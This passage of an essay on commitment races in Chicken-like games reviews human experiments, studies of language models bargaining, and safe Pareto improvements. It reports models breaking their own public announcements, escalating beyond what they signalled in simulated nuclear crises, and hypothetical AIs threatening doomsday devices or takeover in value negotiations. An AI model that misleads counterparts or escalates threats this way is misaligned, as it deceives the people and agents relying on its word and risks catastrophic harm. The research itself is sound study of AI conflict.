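In theory, players can avoid crashes in Chicken by letting a shared coin flip decide who yields. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested signals of this kind with 192 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each player got 7 if both swerved and nothing if both went straight. If only one swerved, that player got 3 and the other got 9. A player should therefore go straight if the other is more than 60% likely to swerve.

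Everyone played 20 rounds without signals and 20 with them, against changing opponents. Before each round with signals, a computer privately recommended a choice to each player. Players knew the odds the computer used and could ignore its recommendations. The researchers tested four sets of odds, each with 48 people.

| Recommendations | Crashes if everyone obeyed | Actual crashes | Recommendations followed |
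|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.9% | – |
| One driver yields, chosen by a fair coin | 0% | 11.3% | 67% |
| Either driver yields or both do, with equal odds | 0% | 14.0% | 73% |
| Both yield in 80% of games, one in the rest | 0% | 16.9% | 60% |
| One yields in 80% of games, neither in the rest | 20% | 19.2% | 54% |

Without recommendations, drivers crashed almost exactly as often as the 16% predicted by the mixed equilibrium. The fair coin reduced crashes by less than a third. Telling both drivers to swerve most of the time, which isn't a correlated equilibrium, didn't help.

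The coin failed partly because people didn't trust it. Drivers followed the instruction to yield 78% of the time, but the instruction to go straight only 57% of the time. Drivers who yielded when told to go straight prevented some crashes. If they had all obeyed, and those told to yield had still done so 78% of the time, about 22% of games would have ended in a crash, more than without any coin.

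Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma looked for the source of this distrust in a 2007 experiment, *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*. In their version of Chicken, each player got 39 if both swerved and 3 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player got 9 and the other got 48. A mediator told exactly one driver to swerve in three-quarters of games and both drivers to swerve in the rest. Duffy and Feltovich report that players followed the advice about 80% of the time.

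Cason and Sharma then matched people with robots that always followed the mediator's advice, and this time people followed it well enough to produce the intended equilibrium. They still did so when another person received the robot's earnings, so a dislike of unequal outcomes is unlikely to explain why they had disobeyed earlier. They had apparently doubted that the other person would obey.

This is encouraging for agents that can inspect each other's code. If each could verify that the other would obey the signal, it could be as confident in the other as people were in the robots. But both would have to accept the signal before either committed, because an agent already bound to go straight won't swerve, whatever the result of the coin flip. The stakes in these experiments were also mild. Compared with yielding, the Pittsburgh players got only 3 points less for crashing and 6 points more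 for going straight when the other driver swerved.

### Language models that expect the other side to swerve

Experiments with language models test agents closer to those Kokotajlo worries about, though few allow the models to bind themselves. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios about dangerous uses of AI, 379 of them structured like Chicken. Payoffs ranged from −10 to 10, but the models usually saw only a description of the consequences. Each model played both sides, making one choice for each.

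The models reached the best joint outcome in 77% of the Chicken scenarios, ranging from 92% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 36% for Qwen3 8B. This usually meant that both sides yielded, although in some scenarios it was just as good if only one did. Many models that readily betrayed each other in the prisoner's dilemma yielded in Chicken, apparently because a crash would be so bad.

Cobben and colleagues then tried to improve the outcomes for six of the models by adding messages or contracts to the descriptions. When the prompts told each side that the other would swerve, crashes in Chicken rose from 6% of games to 26% with non-binding messages and 38% with contracts.

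This is the clearest experimental example of two agents crashing because each expects the other to yield. The more binding the other's promise to swerve appeared, the more often both sides went straight. A contract that really forced one driver to swerve would have made a crash impossible, but here each side only read that the other would swerve.

The models' caution in the basic game may not carry over to other settings. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories made choices in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken more self-interested on average, lowering the share of socially best outcomes by about 11 percentage points. The main tests also matched each model with itself, and outcomes across all six types of game were about 6 points worse when different models played each other. The results don't show that models swerve because they expect a copy to do the same, since they would make the same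 choice if they were only avoiding a crash.

A trusted mediator that sent private recommendations worked best overall, raising the share of socially best outcomes by an average of 31 percentage points across the six types of game. The effect is larger than the Pittsburgh students' modest response to a coin would suggest, but the average includes games in which both sides want the same thing.

### Promises and threats between models

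A model's announcement is a poor substitute for a commitment. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models publicly announced what they would do in games with three to five players and then chose freely. They departed from their announcements 57% of the time on average, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three models in repeated games and found that the same model could follow its announcements reliably in one game but not in another. Llama broke 10% of its announcements in a game about sharing a common resource, but 99% in one about whether to go to a crowded bar.

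*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) placed three language models in simulated nuclear crises and found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85% of Claude's games, 71% of Gemini's and 62% of GPT-5.2's. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time, but 70% of the time at middle levels it went further than it had signalled. An opponent that relied on its early record would have underestimated it when the stakes rose. The models could abandon their signals, so the study can't show what they would do if they could bind themselves.

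Models also don't consistently behave as the "bullies" and "cowards" in Kokotajlo's argument. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others gave in even to threats that gave them no reason to comply, and strong models often gave in to these as readily as to real threats. The researchers had to rewrite their prompts to get varied and sensible responses. A model's response to a threat may therefore depend heavily on its instructions, which would make it hard for an opponent to form an accurate prior.

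Experience with an earlier version of a model may not help much either. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games in almost 52,000 trials. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, it fell from 50% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models.

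Bargaining demands varied less. When different models met, they typically asked for between 32% and 51% of what was available, whether or not they were cooperative in other games. Most of their demands would therefore have been compatible. Affonso also found that 20 of the 25 models had little willingness to take risks. These findings make accidental clashes between such models less likely, but a developer or user could still instruct one to insist on more.

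### Reading the other player's strategy

Some experiments let artificial agents inspect each other. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs to play for them in games such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program received the other's code before play began. Some models wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. This setup is much closer to the one in Kokotajlo's argument than two students at separate computers, but the code shows only the strategy a model submitted, not the reasoning that led the model to choose it.

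*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) goes further by having agents write strategies in ordinary prose for a language model to interpret. It also describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs could read each other's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the most successful entrants ignored it. A program that can't interpret its opponent's code effectively can't see the opponent's strategy, and the opponent may not know this.

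## Ways to delay commitments or make a collision less costly

Agents that race to commit may be able to limit the damage by committing to a procedure instead of a demand, leaving themselves time to withdraw, or replacing the crash with something milder.

### Committing to a procedure

An agent that commits early has to rely on what it knows at the time. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that the agent could instead commit now to a procedure for dealing with whomever it meets. When two agents met, they would use what they knew by then to agree on a description of their situation, then apply an accepted bargaining solution to it, such as the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

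The commenter conceded that the agents would still have to choose which solutions to accept, and so would face the problem of equilibrium selection again. This happens in the earlier example, where agent 1 favoured the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula and agent 2 the Nash formula. Suppose each agent can commit to accepting both formulas or only the one it prefers, and that they toss a coin if both agents accept both formulas.

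| | Agent 2 accepts either | Agent 2 accepts only Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 accepts either | 5.83, 8.33 | 5, 10 |
| Agent 1 accepts only Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.67, 6.67 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken. Agent 1 does better by insisting if it is more than 86% sure that agent 2 will accept either formula, and agent 2 does better by insisting if it is more than 80% sure that agent 1 will. If both are that confident, both insist and get nothing.

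Kokotajlo thought the commitment might be reasonable, but he worried about agents that were otherwise cooperative and refused to settle on a shared description. Other commitments had also looked good to him and turned out to be dangerous. The commenter suggested an escape clause: the agent would follow its procedure unless the other side gave reasons that convinced a trusted "deliberation module". Kokotajlo liked this if the module reasoned from general principles. If it looked for the best expected outcome, it could be bullied like any other consequentialist. Neither of them knew how to specify such a module.

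### A compulsory delay

In Chicken, a driver could commit to swerving if the other driver committed first. That works only if agents can list in advance all the commitments that might clash with theirs. For less predictable cases, the proposed boomerang protocol gives agents time to discover a clash after they have committed. It is as if a steering wheel thrown out of the window flew back to the driver, who could catch it or let it go.

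Agents register their commitments with a shared institution, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body, which records when each one arrives. In the proposal's example, a commitment becomes binding one minute after it is registered. One second into the game, Alice registers a commitment to go straight. Bob registers the same commitment a second later, before he has heard of hers. Each driver can withdraw until their own minute ends.

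They submit these decisions as hashes, strings nobody can read but anyone can later check against the original. Bob's minute ends after Alice's, so the rules let him make his decision depend on hers. He submits "I withdraw if Alice doesn't", and she submits "I don't withdraw". After the deadlines they reveal their decisions. Alice's commitment becomes binding, Bob's lapses, and he swerves.

In this example a win is worth 10, swerving −20 and a crash −100. Bob's conditional decision is at least as good for him as insisting, whatever Alice has decided. If she withdraws, he still gets 10, and if she doesn't, he loses 20 instead of 100. Alice has to consider that he might insist anyway. If the probability of this is u, keeping her commitment is worth

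(1 − u) × 10 + u × (−100) = 10 − 110u,

and withdrawing is worth −20. She should keep it if u is below 3/11, or about 27%.

The delay could easily start new races, and most of the protocol's rules exist to prevent them. The delay has a fixed length because agents would otherwise race to shorten it. If Alice could prove during the delay that she would not withdraw, she would in effect be committed immediately, so the protocol lets anyone who learns her decision early cancel her commitment. Submitting a decision very quickly might also hint that she doesn't intend to withdraw, so agents may have to wait before submitting one. Agents still race to register first, but they don't crash because the loser swerves.

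Another rule lets the drivers improve on a hasty result. Alice normally can't make her decision depend on a later commitment, which pushes Bob to yield, but this rule lets Bob offer her that option. In the example, he proposes that they both stop and he then declares her the braver driver and pays her 1. She gets 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20. Alice could hold out for more until time ran out, so the rules would also set a deadline for offers and a minimum wait before refusing them.

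The protocol is still vulnerable to a driver who can convince others that he will insist. If Alice believes this about Bob, she withdraws and he wins, so a reputation for ruthlessness is valuable. Making everyone anonymous would prevent such reputations, but also good ones. Bob could also announce his decision publicly and pay a reliable intermediary to submit it in a form that nobody else could verify early. Nobody could then cancel his commitment, but Alice might still believe him.

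DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, raises a similar objection to revocable commitments in general. An AI could commit to demanding 60% of a resource unless another AI had made an incompatible demand. But others who saw this condition could exploit it by demanding more, so the AI might prefer an unconditional commitment.

Agents can also avoid the delay by committing somewhere else. The protocol's designer thinks the hardest task is getting an institution to adopt it, and that institution would then have to be the easiest or most credible place to commit. An agent with an advantage in making ruthless commitments has a strong reason to oppose the protocol. The protocol also can't help agents who bargain without contact, because they have no shared register or clock.

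### Why a cheaper crash can be worse

The penalty for overlapping claims and the successive counter-offers were both meant to reduce the damage from a crash, which seems simpler than preventing one. But drivers may take more risks if they know that a crash would be less serious.

Suppose each driver's payoff from a crash is −2 instead of −10. Going straight is worth 3p − 2 and swerving is still worth p − 1, so a driver goes straight when p is above 0.5 instead of 0.9. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight half the time.

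| | Chance of a crash | Expected payoff for each driver |
|---|---|---|
| A crash costs 10 | 1% | −0.1 |
| A crash costs 2 and drivers adapt | 25% | −0.5 |
| A crash costs 2 and drivers behave as before | 1% | −0.02 |

A crash is only a fifth as bad, but it happens 25 times as often, so each driver expects to lose five times as much. The drivers gain only if they keep driving as though they would still lose 10 in a crash. Two drivers who are each 95% sure that the other will yield are clearly better off with the softer crash, because they were going to crash anyway and now lose 2 instead of 10.

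A safe Pareto improvement avoids the problem in the second row. It changes how a conflict plays out without leaving any player worse off, whatever the players would have done otherwise. Economists call any change that helps someone and hurts nobody a Pareto improvement. This kind is "safe" because the players don't have to estimate how the original conflict would have ended.

### Delegates who treat a harmless clash as a war

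Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, introduced the idea with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which it trusts to bargain better than it could itself. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. Having an army is always better, so both commissions raise one. If both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

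The parliaments can instead forbid armies and reward the commissions as though a clash between two unarmed demands were as bad as the war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, so a commission that would have yielded still yields. If both would have demanded the desert, they still do, but the clash no longer harms either country. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one, because otherwise a country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

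The proof that this is a safe Pareto improvement relies on two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider both assumptions mild, but they note that the first generally fails if delegates can make further commitments of their own. That is a serious restriction here, because the delegates might then start a race themselves. The second could fail if delegates react to labels, for example if commissions find an unarmed demand less frightening than an armed one even though the rewards are identical.

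Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be an equilibrium between players whose instructions refer to each other, as long as ordinary play would give each player at least what they could guarantee themselves. Deciding whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every game. The problem becomes easy if the players can invent new moves.

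Chicken has no harmless version of going straight, so the players have to invent one. Each driver's delegate could write "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. If both write "straight", both cars swerve, but the delegates lose as much pay as they would have lost for a crash. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that this might not suit the original dare, in which the winner earns admiration by taking a real risk.

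### Drivers without delegates

If the drivers write on the papers themselves, they know that a clash is harmless, and they have no pay to lose. Their own payoffs in the new game must then have the same structure as in the old one. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) require each player's new payoffs to be the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

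Ordinary Chicken does not allow this. A driver gets 1 for winning and −1 for yielding, and neither payoff can rise without hurting the other driver. Any rescaling that keeps both 1 and −1 fixed also keeps every other payoff fixed, so the crash payoff has to stay at −10. Most earlier methods fail for this reason in games where players can't rule out any move.

Payments between the drivers help if one values winning more than the other. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, a win is worth 6 to the first driver and 5 to the second. Each gets 1 for yielding, 3 if both swerve and −9 in a crash. Suitable payments raise the first driver's payoff from −9 to −6 in a crash and from 1 to 2 for yielding, while the second driver's payoffs stay the same.

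If the drivers value winning equally, they need an outsider. They can sell the outsider a security that pays out if both choose "straight". With the payoffs in the first table, they would agree that if both choose "straight", they will swerve instead of crashing and each pay 10 to the security's holder. Each would still lose 10, so they would have the same reasons to avoid that outcome. A buyer who expected the mixed equilibrium would expect a 1% chance of receiving 20, and would pay up to 0.2. If the drivers split that price equally, each one's expected payoff rises from −0.1 to 0.

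The buyer takes a risk, but the drivers gain whatever they do, as long as the sale doesn't change how they play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the drivers make no other commitments before the sale, since they could otherwise raise the price by committing to drive recklessly. This excludes a driver who has already thrown out the steering wheel. The buyer must also have no influence over the drivers, and the price must stay secret until the game is over.

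### Programs that renegotiate

Players also have to agree on which improvement to adopt, and they may each prefer a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. These players do assign probabilities to what the others will submit, and those probabilities may be wrong.

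In their example, two people each submit a program to choose one of three slots for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses these payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, both people get 0. Each person submits a program that always chooses the slot they prefer, expecting the other's program to yield, so they miss each other and both get 0.

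A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and both sides propose the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they act as the original programs would have. In the example, both could propose the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to a program, as long as the player is certain that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

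To deal with the selection problem, each program can offer a set of acceptable improvements that depends on the other program. The programs then choose from the outcomes in both sets. Under similar assumptions about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players have no reason to refuse a guarantee that each gets at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. The guaranteed minimum is 1 in the meeting example and −1, the payoff for yielding, in Chicken.

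With this fallback, two drivers whose programs would have crashed can each get at least −1 instead of −10. The proof assumes that adding it won't prompt the other driver to do anything worse in return, because the fallback gives the other driver no more than they would get by yielding completely. Players may also fail to agree on anything better than this minimum.

The fallback could still encourage recklessness. If a clash gives each driver only −1, going straight is never worse than swerving, and it is better whenever the other driver might swerve. Two drivers who rely on the fallback may therefore both go straight every time and get −1 each, which is much worse than the −0.1 they expect in ordinary Chicken. The theorem guarantees only that they do better than the same two programs would have done without the fallback, and without it they might have submitted less aggressive programs.

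### What the agenda leaves open

DiGiovanni's agenda focuses on this problem and on whether agents would agree to take part at all. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, the agenda appeared in April 2026, after a February workshop where outside participants asked for clearer concepts and for tests of plainly bad behaviour by AI models.

The agenda's rule is to make conflict less harmful but "bargain as if the costs were the same". In one example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With a safe Pareto improvement, they keep these demands, but if they can't agree, each tries to take over without the device. Two sides could also agree to honour the result of a simulated war, as armies have sometimes let a duel between two champions decide a battle.

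DiGiovanni distinguishes two tests of whether an agent has raised its demands. Under the first, its demands must match those it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. Under the second, they must match those it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% when expecting a refusal. If the other side then does refuse, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. It is unclear which test a cautious counterpart would insist on.

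The 2024 theorems also assume that agents commit simultaneously. This leaves out much of what happens in a race, where an agent that can broadcast its commitment first may hope to influence the other's choice. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds without this assumption, but says the work needs more checking.

The assumption about punishment may fail too. An agent that doesn't want to be exploited might avoid studying the other's program in detail and check only whether it accepts safe Pareto improvements. It might then bargain harder against every program that does. DiGiovanni also thinks the 2024 algorithm offers its fallback too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating aggressively. The algorithm should probably offer the fallback only if the opponent hasn't done this, but the researchers haven't yet formalized this condition.

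Agents must also be able to verify what others would have done in different circumstances. A surrogate goal might make this verification easier. An agent gives its successor a new goal, such as preventing an otherwise harmless event, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor has a reason to threaten to cause that event instead. If the successor gives in as often as it would have without the new goal, the threatener loses nothing, and a threat that is carried out does less harm. Others might only need to check that the successor has the new goal. But the agent may have to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

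DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not overwhelmingly confident that they will. An early AI might make a crude commitment that rules them out, or its developers might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda therefore proposes testing whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements.

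Oesterheld has also pointed out that even if everyone prefers a softened conflict to the original one, they may not prefer it to every other arrangement. A player who can give binding instructions might choose a third arrangement that favours itself. DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to close this gap by allowing for any original program, but their proof depends on the assumptions about punishment.

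### Thinking about adversaries later

Kokotajlo suggested that an agent could also reduce the pressure to commit by controlling the order in which it thinks about different topics. It would keep learning about the world and studying cooperation in general, but would put off thinking in detail about hostile agents and their possible commitments. It could safely think about those agents once it had adopted a bargaining policy with good properties. He thought things might mostly work out if agents were wise enough to do this before they accidentally learned too much about each other.

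This is less drastic than committing before looking, because the agent only has to put off thinking about one subject. But as with the blindfold, the agent may learn about the other side without meaning to, and it has to recognise dangerous thoughts before following them very far.

It may also be impossible to tell whether a policy is sound without thinking about adversaries. In the game against the predictor, Alice's best policy depends on how common crazy predictors are. If she postpones estimating this, she has to choose a policy without the estimate, but making the estimate already involves thinking about opponents who want to influence it. While she waits, others may commit to demands that her eventual policy tells her to refuse.

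DiGiovanni supported a version of this approach in his exchange with Kokotajlo. He would leave most questions about bargaining strategy to more capable AIs, but put something like safe Pareto improvements in place before it is too late. Elsewhere he has argued against leaving everything to AIs, because early ones may be no better at this unfamiliar problem than human specialists, and because people may already have built bad commitments into those AIs.
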